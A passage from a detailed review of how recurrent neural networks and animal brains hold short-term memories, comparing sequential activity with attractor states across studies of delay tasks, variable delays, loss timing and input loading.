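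The paper is inconsistent about the effect of input noise. The main text gives a higher SI for networks with more input noise, while the legend of Supplementary Figure 9 implies a lower one. The effect is tiny either way, so the study gives no good reason to expect this kind of input noise to push networks strongly towards either solution.

### Networks that failed to learn

Leaving out networks that performed badly is reasonable, since a network that has forgotten the stimulus has no memory mechanism to classify. But the filter removed about 40% of the runs, and more from some tasks than from others, which can distort the comparison between tasks.

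Suppose two tasks, A and B, lead to the same SI at the same initial coupling, and the experimenter spreads coupling evenly between 0 and 0.4. Networks learn A at every level, but learn B only if coupling is above 0.2. After the filter, the average coupling is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B. With a slope of 1.20, the average SI for B would be 0.12 higher, even though the task had no direct effect on SI.

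A regression that includes both task and coupling can correct for this imbalance if coupling has the same effect in both tasks. It cannot estimate what the failed networks would have done if they had succeeded with longer training or a different learning rate. The R² of 0.20 therefore applies only to the networks that learned, under the tasks and settings in this sweep.

### Changing the output, the input and earlier training

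Orhan and Ma also changed features of the tasks. In one set of experiments, networks that had to produce a sine wave instead of a constant output had more sequential activity. This fits the wider pattern they reported, that tasks with more complex timing tend to raise the SI.

Part of this increase may reflect how the network generates its response rather than how it stores the stimulus. The SI covers the whole trial, including the response period, when at least some units must change their activity to produce a sine wave through a fixed readout.

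Varying the delay from trial to trial made activity less sequential. When the delay is always 1,000 ms, a network can rely on a pattern of activity that reaches the right state at exactly that moment. This no longer works if the network may have to respond earlier or later.

In another experiment, adding an input that represented motion but was irrelevant to the response raised the SI. The motion signal carried no information about which stimulus to remember, but it could drive different units at different times. As in the earlier example of units that only track time, the SI alone does not show whether the motion signal changed the memory or added a separate pattern of activity.

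Orhan and Ma also studied networks with Hebbian short-term plasticity, in which a connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active together. Such connections can hold part of the memory themselves, but the SI does not measure that part.

Finally, they examined prior training on another task. The weights learned on the first task become the initial weights for the second, which extends the question about initial coupling from random weights to learned ones. This is closer to the situation of a laboratory animal, which has already learned a great deal before an experiment begins. Two networks with the same size, task, penalty and loss in the final stage of training can still start that stage with very different dynamics.

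### The weights behind the sequences

To see how trained networks produced their activity, Orhan and Ma ordered the units by peak time and compared the connections in each direction. A "forward" connection runs from a unit that peaks earlier to one that peaks later.

In the five-unit chain, the average weight is 1 for connections one place forward and 0 for all others. In a network with symmetric weights, the averages are the same in both directions.

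In Orhan and Ma's networks, forward connections were stronger than backward ones. Only networks with a high SI also had a sharp, asymmetric peak, in which units strongly excited others that came shortly after them in the order. Networks with nearly persistent activity had the same general bias without this peak, so Orhan and Ma interpreted them as slowed sequences rather than a separate class.

Suppose each unit in the chain instead keeps 80% of its activity at each step and passes 20% to the next. Activity then spends an average of five steps at each unit instead of one, and it spreads over several units as it travels. If each unit keeps 99% and passes on 1%, the first unit still has 37% of its starting activity after 100 steps. During a delay of that length, its firing would decline slowly, and most of the activity would remain in the first two units. Yet the connections still run in only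 one direction, and the activity is moving toward the end of the chain.

The evidence is strongest for networks with a high SI. In a nearly persistent network, peak times can be accidental, so the order of the units means less. Sorting units by peak time can also produce some forward bias by itself, because if one unit happens to excite another strongly, the second will tend to peak later, even in a network with random weights. A sharp peak in the forward direction is therefore more informative than a slight difference between the two directions.

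The finding does not extend to every network with steady activity. Ghazizadeh and Ching's direct fixed-point networks were not moving slowly through a sequence. Although they were trained differently, they show that training can produce more than one kind of persistent activity.

### Networks trained to fire in sequence

In *Recurrent Network Models Of Sequence Generation And Memory* (2016), Rajan, Harvey and Tank had trained networks to produce sequences directly, which Orhan and Ma did not do. The target sequences came from an experiment that Harvey, Coen and Tank published in 2012. Mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, and a visual cue in the first third indicated whether to turn left or right. The middle third looked the same on both kinds of trial, so the mouse had to remember the cue or the planned turn. In the posterior parietal cortex, a region that links sensory information to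 action, neurons fired one after another as the mouse ran, in sequences that differed between left and right trials.

Rajan and colleagues first tested whether an untrained network would produce sequential activity. They built a network with one unit for each of 437 recorded neurons, pooled from six mice. Its random weights made its activity chaotic. When they sorted the units by the timing of their activity, the result looked sequential, but it accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in the recordings, even with time-varying external input. Plots of sorted activity can therefore be misleading, because some unit in a chaotic network will happen to be active at any given time.

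They then gave each unit a target, the average activity of one recorded neuron over the 10.5-second trial. At each step, the training algorithm compared the unit's input with its target and corrected the weights immediately, so it did not need to trace an error at the response back through the delay, as gradient descent does. Rajan and colleagues trained only the outgoing connections of a randomly chosen fraction of the units and left the other connections random.

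Changing 12% of the connections was enough for the network to reproduce 85% of the variation in the recordings. The recorded sequence differed greatly from the activity of a chain. A bump of activity with a fixed shape, moving from neuron to neuron, accounted for only 40% of the variation in the averaged recordings and 10–15% on single trials.

The network that modeled the memory task had 569 units: 211 for a left sequence, 226 for a right sequence and 132 for a sequence that occurred on both kinds of trial. Its inputs differed between left and right trials during the cue but were identical during the delay. With 16% of its connections trained, the network distinguished the two kinds of trial by running the appropriate sequence and silencing the units of the other.

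This experiment shows that a mostly random network can hold a memory in a sequence. It does not show that the maze task favours sequences, because the targets specified when every unit should fire. Rajan and colleagues describe their models as "constructed without bias or assumptions". That description fits the wiring, which they did not design in advance, but not the activity.

Their own comparison with a fixed-point memory makes the role of the targets clear. They used the same training method but gave the units constant targets, and it produced a network that stored the choice in steady activity. They measured how well each network separated the trial types with a selectivity index:

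| Targets | Connections trained | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised sequences | 10% | 0.91 |
| Recorded parietal activity | 16% | 0.85 |
| Constant activity | 23% | 0.81 |

Rajan and colleagues concluded that sequences and fixed points perform comparably, and the total change in the weights was also similar. So the task could be solved either way, and the choice of target determined which solution appeared. Orhan and Ma removed this choice by specifying only the output, so they could see which solution training would find.

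### One sequence, two mechanisms

The two studies also found different patterns in the weights. Rajan and colleagues examined the weights of 500-unit networks trained on an idealised sequence, in which every unit had the same brief burst of activity at a different time. Training changed all the connections in one network and only 8% of them in another.

They sorted the units by their place in the sequence and averaged the weights between units that were the same distance apart. In the fully trained network, these averages were asymmetric, as in Orhan and Ma's highly sequential networks. In the sparsely trained network, nearby units excited each other about equally in both directions, and more distant units tended to inhibit each other.

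To test what these averages could do, the researchers built new networks in which every weight took the average value for its distance. The network built from the fully trained weights produced a moving bump of activity, while the one built from the sparsely trained weights produced a stationary bump. The average connections in the sparse network could therefore keep a small group of units active but could not move the activity along.

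The activity moved because individual weights deviated from the average for their distance and each unit received its own time-varying input, both of which the averages left out. Together, these gave more drive to units about to become active than to those that had just been active. Neither the average weights alone nor the deviations alone could reproduce the original sequence.

The external input represented what the mouse saw and felt as it ran. It repeated exactly on every trial and continued through the delay. During the delay it was the same for left and right, but it reliably signaled how far the trial had progressed, so the network did not have to generate the timing of its sequence alone. Orhan and Ma's experiment with irrelevant motion input similarly showed that an input carrying no information about the remembered item can make activity more sequential.

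The comparison also limits what a researcher can infer from the SI. The fully trained and sparsely trained networks learned the same target sequence, so a score based only on activity would be similar for both, even though the fully trained network moved its activity through asymmetric connections and the sparsely trained one relied on changing input. The units also differ between the studies, although descriptions of those in the earlier study conflict. Orhan and Ma describe them as tanh units, whereas Rajan and colleagues give a sigmoid function, which keeps activity between 0 and 1.

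Units that carry no information about a memory may still help to maintain it. Rajan and colleagues trained 25% of the connections in a 500-unit network to hold five memories, each in a separate sequence. This worked when about 3% of the units were active at a time. When fewer than 1.6% were active, the network still produced sequences but did not retain which item it was storing. Adding a small group of units, 4% of the total, restored the memory by supplying drive that the sparser sequences needed. These units fired in the same order on every trial, so a decoder could not identify the remembered item from their activity.

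Small changes to the weights disrupted the sparsely trained network, and adding noise during training made it only slightly more robust. The model's performance also fell sharply once noise during the trial passed a certain level. The mice chose correctly on about 83% of trials, so if they guessed whenever they forgot the cue, they forgot it on about a third of trials. The model could reproduce this rate of forgetting, but only when the noise was close to the level where its performance fell.

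### Two experiments with mice

Goard, Pho and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices*, found steadier activity than in the maze recordings, using a different task. With their heads held in place, mice watched moving stripes for two seconds. After a delay of 0, 3 or 6 seconds, a spout moved within reach. The mouse had to lick it if the stripes had been horizontal and refrain if they had been vertical. It could do this by remembering either the stripes or the planned response.

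The researchers recorded from the visual cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and the frontal motor cortex. Among parietal neurons whose activity rose during the task, 11% stayed active longer when the delay was longer. In the frontal motor cortex, 33% stayed active through the delay. Across the recordings, most delay-sensitive neurons became active early in the trial and then kept firing or ramped up. Few neurons fired for only a short part of the delay, as they would in a sequence.

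Goard and colleagues also tested which regions the mice needed. They used light to activate inhibitory neurons for two seconds, which silenced the surrounding cortex. They measured performance with d′, which is zero when an animal cannot distinguish the two stimuli and rises as its accuracy improves.

| Region silenced | During the stimulus | During the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal cortex | d′ fell from 1.81 to 0.27 | No significant change |
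| Frontal motor cortex | d′ fell from 1.37 to −0.05 | d′ fell from 1.60 to 0.32 |

The parietal cortex was active during the delay, but the mice did not need that activity to remember what to do. Earlier work had found that mice need the parietal cortex for visual decisions, but it used slower methods that could not silence the region during the delay alone. Parietal activity patterns clearly differ between this task and the maze experiment, but the recordings therefore do not establish that the memory itself was sequential in one task and persistent in the other.

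Goard and colleagues suggested that the difference came from the motor plan. In their task, the plan to lick when the spout arrived stayed the same throughout the delay. In the maze, the plan may change as the mouse moves, because what it must do next depends on where it is. Orhan and Ma's simulations suggest that the remembered choice could instead stay the same while the changing scene drives different neurons in turn.

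An experiment could separate these explanations by showing a mouse a moving scene during the delay while it only has to prepare a lick, so that its plan stays the same. The scene should make parietal activity more sequential if motion input is enough, but have little effect if the changing plan matters.

The tasks also differ in how well the animal could predict the end of the delay. In the maze, the delay lasted as long as the mouse took to run through the middle section, and the mouse could see the turn getting closer. Goard and colleagues mixed their three delays at random, so a mouse could not know whether the spout would arrive immediately, after three seconds or after six.

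## Fixed and variable delays

Varying the delay made activity less sequential in Orhan and Ma's networks. Because of how the memory is read out, an unpredictable delay should favour a stable code, but it need not produce an attractor. The relevant network experiments date from 2014 to 2023.

### One readout for every delay

Suppose a network has to output +1 after a left stimulus and −1 after a right one. Let z_s be the correct output for stimulus s, r_s(T) the network's state after a delay of T steps, and w the readout weights. If the delay always lasts 12 steps, training imposes one condition for each stimulus:

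w · r_s(12) = z_s

Before step 12, the activity can do anything. The two-unit loop described earlier meets the condition because it is back at its starting point after 12 steps.

If the delay varies, the same weights have to work at every delay in the training set D:

w · r_s(T) = z_s for every T in D

Subtracting the condition for one delay from the condition for another gives

w · [r_s(T) − r_s(T′)] = 0

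Any change in activity between two trained delays must lie in the null space of the readout. With delays from 10 to 20 steps, the loop does not meet this condition. A fixed point meets it because once the activity has stopped changing, a readout that is correct at one delay is correct at all later ones. A fixed point also needs no extra units to cover longer delays, whereas a chain does. It is therefore an efficient solution when delays vary widely.

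An attractor is not the only solution, however. The condition constrains activity in only one direction, so the activity of a 100-unit network can keep changing in the other 99. For example, a chain of 100 units can pass along a pulse of +1 for left or −1 for right. The sum of the units stays constant until the pulse leaves the last one, so the network would be correct at every delay from 20 to 80 steps without an attractor to hold the memory.

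The condition also applies only at the delays used in training. If these were 12, 24 and 36 steps, the loop would be correct at all three but wrong at 18.

Many tasks have looser requirements than the equations. If the network only has to choose between left and right, its output can shrink or grow during the delay as long as the sign stays correct. If a go signal or a second stimulus ends the delay, the network can process its state further before it responds, so different states at different delays can still lead to the same response.

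### Testing networks at new delays

If variable delays produce a more stable code, networks trained on them should perform better at delays that were not in their training. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* (Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield, 2023) tested this on networks of 200 rectified-linear units. Each network received two colours at once, one at each of two locations. After a first delay, a cue indicated one location, and after a second delay the network had to report the colour that had appeared there. The loss depended only on the output at the final step.

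Piwek and colleagues trained 30 networks with both delays fixed at 7 steps, and another 30 with every combination of 2, 6, 7 and 9 steps for the two delays. They then measured the average error on the colour wheel at a familiar delay and at two new ones. Random guessing would give an average error of 90°.

| Delay in the test | Trained on 7 steps only | Trained on 2, 6, 7 and 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
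| 7 steps (familiar) | 16.4° | 7.7° |
| 4 steps (new) | 87.1° | 36.5° |
| 10 steps (new) | 81.3° | 18.6° |

The networks trained with a fixed delay did little better than guessing at either new delay. Their memory was in a usable form at step 7 but not at step 4 or step 10, which is consistent with the readout argument. The networks trained with variable delays did much better, although their errors also rose.

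Piwek and colleagues were surprised that this second group did worse at 4 steps, inside the training range, than at 10 steps, outside it. Following the readout argument, the reason may be that 10 steps is only one step longer than a trained delay, while 4 steps is midway between the trained delays of 2 and 6, where training did not constrain the output. The error at 4 steps is also evidence against a simple attractor account. If the activity had reached a fixed point by step 2 and stayed there, the output would have been as accurate at step 4 as at steps 2 and 6.

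Besides their delays, the two groups differed in noise and training loss. The fixed-delay networks had noise in their units and stopped training at a loss of 0.0036, while the variable-delay networks had no noise and stopped at a much lower loss of 0.0005. Piwek and colleagues attribute the overall difference in performance between the groups to these two choices. However, these choices cannot easily explain why the same fixed-delay networks went from 16.4° to more than 80° when only the delay changed. Still, the experiment does not establish how well fixed-delay networks would have performed at new delays if they had trained without noise and to the same low loss.

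Cross-temporal decoding showed a much smaller difference. Piwek and colleagues fitted decoders to pairs of colours and divided the decoders' accuracy at other moments by their accuracy at the moment used for fitting. This ratio averaged 0.61 with variable delays and 0.59 with a fixed delay. The difference was barely significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.044) and would not have been significant in a two-tailed test.

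Both ratios are also low. The reported averages imply that decoders were almost perfect when tested at the moment they were fitted to, and chance was 50%, so a code that did not carry over to other moments would give a ratio of about 0.5 and a perfectly stable code would give 1. Piwek and colleagues call the code in both groups stable because decoding at other moments was better than chance, but on this scale both codes were mostly dynamic. The average covers both delays, so it may miss a shorter stable period. In the variable-delay networks, decoders carried over well between moments for about six steps after the cue.

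The readout also had to work for both locations, which is similar to having to work at several delays. Before the cue, the networks kept the colours for the two locations in planes of activity at right angles to each other. After the cue, the plane for the cued colour had nearly the same orientation whichever location was cued, so one readout could easily serve both. This happened with both fixed and variable delays. But networks trained with a very short second delay kept the planes at right angles and still learned the task, so a shared readout does not require the planes to have the same orientation.

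### Changing activity despite variable delays

Some networks hold memories in changing activity even when the delay varies. In *Emergence of task-dependent representations in working memory circuits*, Savin and Triesch (2014) trained networks of 250 binary units to remember which of four stimuli had appeared. They compared a fixed delay with one that varied uniformly between one step and a maximum, which they raised during training.

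The learning rule gave a connection credit when its sending unit fired one step before its receiving unit, and took credit away when the two fired in the opposite order. At the response, a reward of +1 or −1 turned this credit into a weight change, without tracing errors back through the delay. Each unit also adjusted its threshold so that it fired about 3% of the time.

The delay schedule affected how well the activity encoded elapsed time. The states at different times after a stimulus formed distinct clusters when the delay was fixed, but the clusters overlapped when it varied. Savin and Triesch explain the overlap with reasoning similar to the readout argument, that the output units only needed to separate the stimuli, whatever the delay. Units in the variable-delay networks still fired at specific times after the stimulus. Learning had arranged the connections into largely separate feedforward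 chains, one for each stimulus.

The learning rule and the firing limit both help to explain the chains. The rule strengthens connections that run forward in time, and the limit makes persistent activity difficult. Each stimulus appeared on a quarter of the trials, so a unit that stayed active for five of a trial's ten steps whenever its own stimulus appeared would fire 12.5% of the time, four times the target. If different units fire at successive steps, each can stay below the limit. The delays were also very short, at most five steps in the network whose selectivity Savin and Triesch examined, so a short chain could cover all of them.

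Activity in networks trained by gradient descent can also keep changing. In *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Ichikawa and Kaneko, 2021), networks of 256 units received a noisy sine wave and, after a delay, a second wave. They then had to report which wave had the higher frequency. The delay varied between 25 and 35 steps during training.

Activity oscillated throughout the delay, and by the end the oscillation was smaller when the first frequency was higher. The starting phase of the wave, which was irrelevant to the task, affected only where the state lay on the loop. After the delay, the second wave pushed the state one way or the other along a third direction, depending on the size of the oscillation, and this produced the correct answer.

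When Ichikawa and Kaneko withheld the second wave, the oscillation slowly grew until the network settled into the same limit cycle for every frequency, losing the memory of the frequency. This took about a dozen times as long as the first wave and the delay combined, so the memory lasted through a normal trial. The limit cycle was an attractor, but the network stored the frequency in the changing activity that preceded it. The same mechanism appeared when the delay varied between 75 and 105 steps.

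These delays varied but were still fairly predictable, since in both settings the longest was only 1.4 times the shortest, compared with 4.5 times in Piwek and colleagues' experiment. The network had to hold a usable memory over a window of 10 or 30 steps, which it could do even if its activity drifted slowly. A wider range of delays might have ruled out this solution, but Ichikawa and Kaneko did not report testing one.

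Whether the remembered information is continuous or discrete may also matter. The frequencies could take any value between 1 and 5, so an attractor storing them would have to be continuous. Ichikawa and Kaneko argue that continuous attractors need special conditions, and they found none in their trained networks. They contrast these networks with ones trained on a few separate frequencies, which store them at separate fixed points. If so, variable delays would favour a fixed point more strongly for a choice between left and right than for a graded value.

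### Keeping time as well as content

Besides permitting changing activity, a predictable delay allows an animal or a network to prepare for when it will need the memory. Preparing requires a signal that depends on time, which no readout can produce from a constant state. If r(t) is the same from step 20 to step 80, then w · r(t) is too, whatever the weights.

One network can nevertheless keep time and hold a stable memory if the two readouts use different directions, so that changes in activity cancel in the memory readout but not in the time readout. In the simplest case, one unit stays at +1 or −1 to store the choice, and another rises by 0.01 at each step to track time.

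Cueva, Saez and colleagues examined how the need to keep time affects activity in the 2018 preprint *Low dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding*. They trained a network on a task in which a monkey feels a vibration at one of seven frequencies, waits three or six seconds, and compares it with a second vibration. When the network only had to compare the frequencies, it stored the first one at fixed points. When it also had to predict when the second vibration would arrive, its activity changed slowly through the delay, as neural activity did in recordings from monkeys.

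This comparison separates the effect of having to keep time from the effect of the delay itself. The network needed to track time only when the loss included an output that depended on it. The fixed points differ from the oscillations that Ichikawa and Kaneko found in a similar task. The small set of frequencies could explain the difference, but so could the two studies' different training methods.

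The monkey recordings support the same idea. Cueva and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the activity of many neurons how much time had passed since the last event. If activity stays at a fixed point, the classifier performs at chance. The classifier estimated time more precisely in two tasks that required monkeys to judge or reproduce a duration than in the vibration task, where timing could help but was not essential. In all three tasks, most of the information about time came from steady ramps in firing. When they subtracted each neuron's ramp, the classifier's performance fell nearly to chance.

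A fourth task shows that a predictable delay does not always produce visibly changing activity. Monkeys saw a picture and then waited 1.5 seconds to find out whether they would receive a reward. After the first half second, the classifier could hardly distinguish one moment from another, even though the expected reward was still easy to decode. Cueva and colleagues caution that the delay may have been too short to reveal slow changes. In the vibration task, the classifier also could not distinguish moments within the same half second, but it could distinguish moments more than a second apart.

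### From ramps to sequences

Zhou, Seay and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplexing working memory and time in the trajectories of neural networks*, also varied whether networks had to keep time, but they found sequences instead of ramps. They first tested people, who saw one of two shapes, waited, and then judged whether a second shape matched it. One shape usually came before a delay of 1 second and the other before a delay of 2.2 seconds. Participants learned when to expect the second shape, although they were not asked to and did not need to for the task. They performed worse on the 20% of trials in which the researchers swapped the delays.

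The researchers then trained 17 networks on each of three tasks. In the memory task, the network only had to detect whether the shapes matched. In the combined task, a second output also had to rise in anticipation of the second shape. Because each shape predicted a different delay, the network had to track time separately for each shape. The third task required the network to judge the interval but not to remember the first shape.

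Networks trained on the memory task mostly settled at fixed points. In the combined task, units fired in a different sequence for each shape, so the active units indicated both the shape and the time since it had appeared. Networks trained on the interval task often ran the same sequence for both shapes, then settled into steady activity once the short delay had passed. This was sufficient because they only had to distinguish a short delay from a long one.

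The contrast between tasks was only partial. Some networks developed sequences in the memory task. Even when activity looked persistent, a decoder could recover a good deal of information about elapsed time, so the activity was still changing slightly.

The way the sequences developed suggests that timing caused them. Early in training on the combined task, activity was steady. It then began to ramp, and later it broke up into sequences. The networks detected matches well early on, but their timing was poor and kept improving as the sequences formed. A researcher who stopped training as soon as memory performance was good would have found steady or ramping activity instead of sequences.

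Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with other settings, in 366 networks altogether. Activity in the combined task was almost always more complex than in the other two. The exception was a group of networks with softplus units, a smoothed version of rectified-linear units whose output never reaches zero. These networks used ramps in the combined task, although they trained less well and kept time less accurately. The type of unit may therefore help explain why Cueva and colleagues found ramps. Their networks, according to Zhou and colleagues, used tanh units and were also smaller.

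The sequences unexpectedly depended more on inhibitory connections than on excitatory ones. Each unit in these networks was either excitatory or inhibitory. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the weights of the excitatory connections, the networks still responded correctly on about 75% of trials. Shuffling the inhibitory weights reduced performance nearly to chance. The inhibitory units suppressed most of the network, except the units that were active or about to become active. This differs from Savin and Triesch's chains, in which excitation passed directly from one group to the next.

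Changing activity can also correct errors. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the networks midway through the delay and compared the result with an undisturbed run that had the same noise. The disturbed activity moved back towards its original path and rejoined it at about the right time. In the combined task, the sequences recovered about as well as the near-constant activity in the memory task. The path attracted nearby states while it lasted, although the network never came to rest on it. Zhou and colleagues call this a dynamic attractor.

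The networks also remained accurate at new delays between the short and the long one, unlike Piwek and colleagues' fixed-delay networks, so the sequences did not tie the memory to the trained delays. Learning to respond at two delays after each shape may have encouraged a readout that worked along the whole path.

### Random delays in animals

Animal experiments disagree on the effect of random delays. Piwek and colleagues cite *Discrete attractor dynamics underlies persistent activity in the frontal cortex* (Inagaki, Fontolan and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that mice form more stable dynamics, such as attractor states, when they cannot know how long a delay will last. Zhou and colleagues summarise evidence that in a premotor area, which helps to prepare movements, a fixed delay produced transient activity and random delays produced more persistent and stable patterns, as the readout argument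 would suggest. But they also cite a study of the prefrontal cortex that found the opposite, with more sequential activity when the delay was random.

One possible reason for the conflict is that tracking time can still help when the delay is random. If a delay is equally likely to last any whole number of steps from 25 to 35, it has a 1 in 11 chance of ending at step 25. If it has not ended by step 34, it is certain to end at step 35. An animal that tracks elapsed time can therefore prepare better as the delay goes on. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in people, who responded faster after the longer delay because the second shape could no longer come early.

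An experimenter can remove this advantage by giving the delay the same chance of ending at every step. Most delays are then short and a few are very long. This schedule would test the readout argument more cleanly than an even spread of delays, because the memory would have to be available at every step and tracking elapsed time would not help the network predict when the response is due.

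## When errors are counted and how the stimulus is loaded

Counting errors during the delay can also make a network keep its memory available at every step, without changing the delays. The condition w · r_s(T) = z_s then applies whenever the loss compares the output with the target, not only at the response. If errors count from the start of the stimulus, one readout has to work throughout the trial. The loss does not directly constrain activity before the go signal if errors count only after that signal.

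The effect of this choice depends partly on how the stimulus enters the network. Most earlier work on attractor networks focused on how connections maintain a memory and paid little attention to how the input loads it. In *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) asked which activity at the start of the delay leaves the clearest memory at the end. In networks with unconstrained weights, the best starting activity was nearly at right angles to the attractor state. The code is therefore dynamic early in the delay, while the activity moves toward the attractor where it ends.

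### A two-variable illustration

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two numbers describe a network's state during the delay, and that they change at these rates:

x1′ = k x2

x2′ = −x2

Nothing makes x1 decay, so it keeps whatever value it has once x2 has died away. Every state with x2 = 0 is a fixed point, and these points form a line attractor along x1, the persistent direction. While x2 lasts, it drives x1 with strength k. Adding up that drive over time gives the final memory:

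x1(0) + k x2(0)

With k = 3, the value of x1 develops as follows from three starts of size 1:

| Time | Start along x1 | Start along x2 | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.59 | 2.78 |
| End | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.16 |

The best starting direction is (1, 3), about 72° from x1. It works better than starting along x2 because it also puts a little activity directly into x1.

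The best direction depends on when the memory is needed. For a readout of x1 at time T, it is (1, 3(1 − e^−T)), which lies 16° from x1 at T = 0.1 and 50° away at T = 0.5. Stroud and colleagues describe this as a kind of trade-off between speed and accuracy. It is better to start along the persistent direction if the information is needed at once, and along the direction that grows the most, which they call the most amplifying mode, if there is a delay.

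The same example produces a dynamic code. Suppose left trials begin at the best start, right trials begin at its exact opposite, and a decoder's readings of both variables include random noise of typical size 1. A decoder fitted at time 0 is right on about 84% of trials at that time. A decoder fitted at the end of the delay uses only x1, so it is right on 99.9% of trials at the end but only about 62% at time 0.

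With symmetric weights, x2 can drive x1 only as strongly as x1 drives x2. Here x1 does not drive x2, so k must be 0. Activity that starts along x1 then ends at 1, activity that starts along x2 ends at 0, and the advantage disappears. Larger symmetric networks behave the same way because their eigenvectors are at right angles, so activity outside the persistent directions cannot feed into them. The advantage therefore requires non-normal connectivity.

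It also requires a limit on the size of the starting state. Without one, a network could begin at x1 = 3.16 and stay there, but that state is more than three times as large as the best starting state. Stroud and colleagues showed that, for long enough delays, the most amplifying starting state also comes close to minimising total activity over the trial.

### Symmetric and unconstrained networks

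The analysis above is exact only for linear networks, so Stroud and colleagues also trained nonlinear ones, ten with symmetric weights and ten without that constraint. Each network had 50 rectified-linear units and had to remember which of six locations a stimulus had occupied. They set the activity at the start of the delay directly instead of simulating the stimulus, and optimized the pattern of that activity during training while keeping its overall size fixed.

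In the symmetric networks, the best starting patterns were noisy versions of the final patterns. Activity moved straight to the nearest attractor and changed little on the way, and a decoder fitted late in the delay worked at every earlier moment. In the unconstrained networks, the best starting patterns were nearly at right angles to the final patterns. Activity often rose and fell before it settled, and a decoder fitted late in the delay did poorly at the beginning.

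To test whether these starts affected performance, the researchers froze the weights and retrained only the starts. The six attractors span a five-dimensional subspace, called the persistent subspace. The starts had to lie within this subspace in one condition and at right angles to it in the other.

Symmetric networks performed as well as before when activity started inside the persistent subspace, but much worse when it started outside, where it often settled on the wrong attractor. Unconstrained networks lost accuracy at the end of the delay when activity had to start inside the subspace, but not when it had to start outside. Because the weights did not change, these differences in accuracy must come from how the stimulus was loaded. Networks trained to form a ring attractor gave similar results.

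The effect also occurs without specially arranged connections. In 100 linear networks of 1,000 neurons with random weights, the most amplifying direction was again far from the persistent one, and the angle between them approached 90° as networks grew. A large random network contains many short feedforward paths, which together can turn an input into persistent activity. With symmetric weights, the two directions coincided at every network size.

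This is another reason to be careful about models with symmetric connections. Researchers often chose such connections because they guarantee mathematically that activity will settle. But they also rule out most dynamic coding before training begins, so a stable code in such a model may reflect the constraint on its weights more than the demands of the task.

### Moving the start of the loss

Stroud and colleagues then trained networks on the whole task, with an input that lasted 0.25 seconds. The go signal came between 0.75 and 2 seconds after the stimulus began. Training adjusted the input, recurrent and readout weights, with a penalty on activity but no instruction about how to load the memory. The networks differed mainly in the period over which output errors counted:

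| Loss | When errors counted | What the trained networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-delay | From the start of the stimulus to the go signal | Kept a stable code throughout, with activity close to its attractor by the end of the stimulus |
| Full-delay | From the end of the stimulus to the go signal | Behaved much like the cue-delay networks |
| Just-in-time | From 0.75 seconds after the stimulus began to the go signal | Began with a dynamic code, then settled on attractors with a stable one |
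| After-go-time | For half a second after the go signal | Produced largely sequential activity and formed no attractors |

The networks in the first and last rows reproduce the two classic models of short-term memory with the same architecture and task. The just-in-time loss produces a combination of the two. Errors in the first half second after the stimulus did not count, so networks trained with this loss could start from an amplifying direction. They then had to produce the correct output until the go signal.

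Variable delays do not always lead networks to form attractors. With the after-go-time loss, the networks formed none even though the delay varied, because they could transform their state between the go signal and the response. With a fixed delay, the same loss always produced purely sequential activity. Piwek and colleagues, who counted errors only at the final step, also found mostly dynamic codes even when delays varied.

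The comparison is partly confounded because the researchers also varied the weight of output errors relative to the activity penalty. They gave errors the largest weight in the just-in-time loss and the smallest in the after-go-time loss so that all the networks could learn. The cue-delay and full-delay losses had equal weights, but they also produced similar networks. The weighting is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since each code became stable in the same period that errors counted.

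Counting errors throughout the delay does not guarantee that a network will store the memory on an attractor. Fewer than half of the networks that Ghazizadeh and Ching trained this way did so. The loss specifies what the readout must produce and for how long, but several mechanisms can satisfy it.

### Correcting errors after the delay

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction*, examined how the period between the go signal and the response can reduce errors as well as transform a memory into an output. Their networks had 256 noisy tanh units and had to reproduce a colour after a delay of up to one second. They first trained the networks on all colours equally often, then trained 50 of them further with four colours more common than the rest, and another 50 with all colours still equally common.

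The networks trained on common colours remembered those colours more accurately. To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues ran one network on a common colour until the end of an 800 ms delay, copied its state into a second network, and let the second network produce the response. Since the same unit can play different roles in two networks, they first matched units by preferred colour. In a second version, they rotated, scaled and shifted the whole pattern of activity to fit, and got similar results.

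The error was smaller when a network trained on common colours produced the response, regardless of which kind of network had held the memory. The part of the trial after the delay therefore contributed to the improvement on its own.

During the delay, the networks trained on common colours formed attractors near those colours, which limited drift. After the delay, they mapped a wider range of states to each common colour, so a memory that had drifted could still produce the right answer. This wider range came partly from activity that converged after the go signal and partly from readout weights that favoured the common colours. The drawback was that responses to similar colours shifted towards the nearest common one.

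Comparing states at the end of the delay could thus underestimate how well a network remembers. If activity in two networks has spread equally far from the correct state, their errors may still differ if one network maps more of the surrounding states to the right colour.

These networks also complicate the rule suggested by the after-go-time loss, because they formed attractors even though nothing required the colour to be readable before the response. Their loss did count output errors during the delay, but the target was silence whatever the colour. One possible reason they formed attractors is the type of unit. Stroud and colleagues switched from rectified-linear to tanh units when they wanted a ring attractor, because the limit on a tanh unit's activity made one much easier to form. The two studies also differed in their stimuli and training schedules, so comparing them cannot show which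 difference mattered.

### A test in monkey prefrontal cortex

Dynamic coding early in a delay does not by itself show that a circuit loads its memory efficiently. In simulations by Stroud and colleagues, inputs in random directions produced an early dynamic code followed by a stable one, as amplifying inputs did, but left a weaker memory for the same amount of noise. The researchers therefore needed a measure that could distinguish the two kinds of input.

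Researchers compared two sets of directions in a network: the quarter that amplified activity most and the quarter in which activity persisted longest. At each moment, they calculated how much of the difference between stimuli lay in each set. With random inputs, both shares began at chance and rose. With the most amplifying inputs, the amplifying share began high and fell, while the persistent share rose from chance and overtook it.

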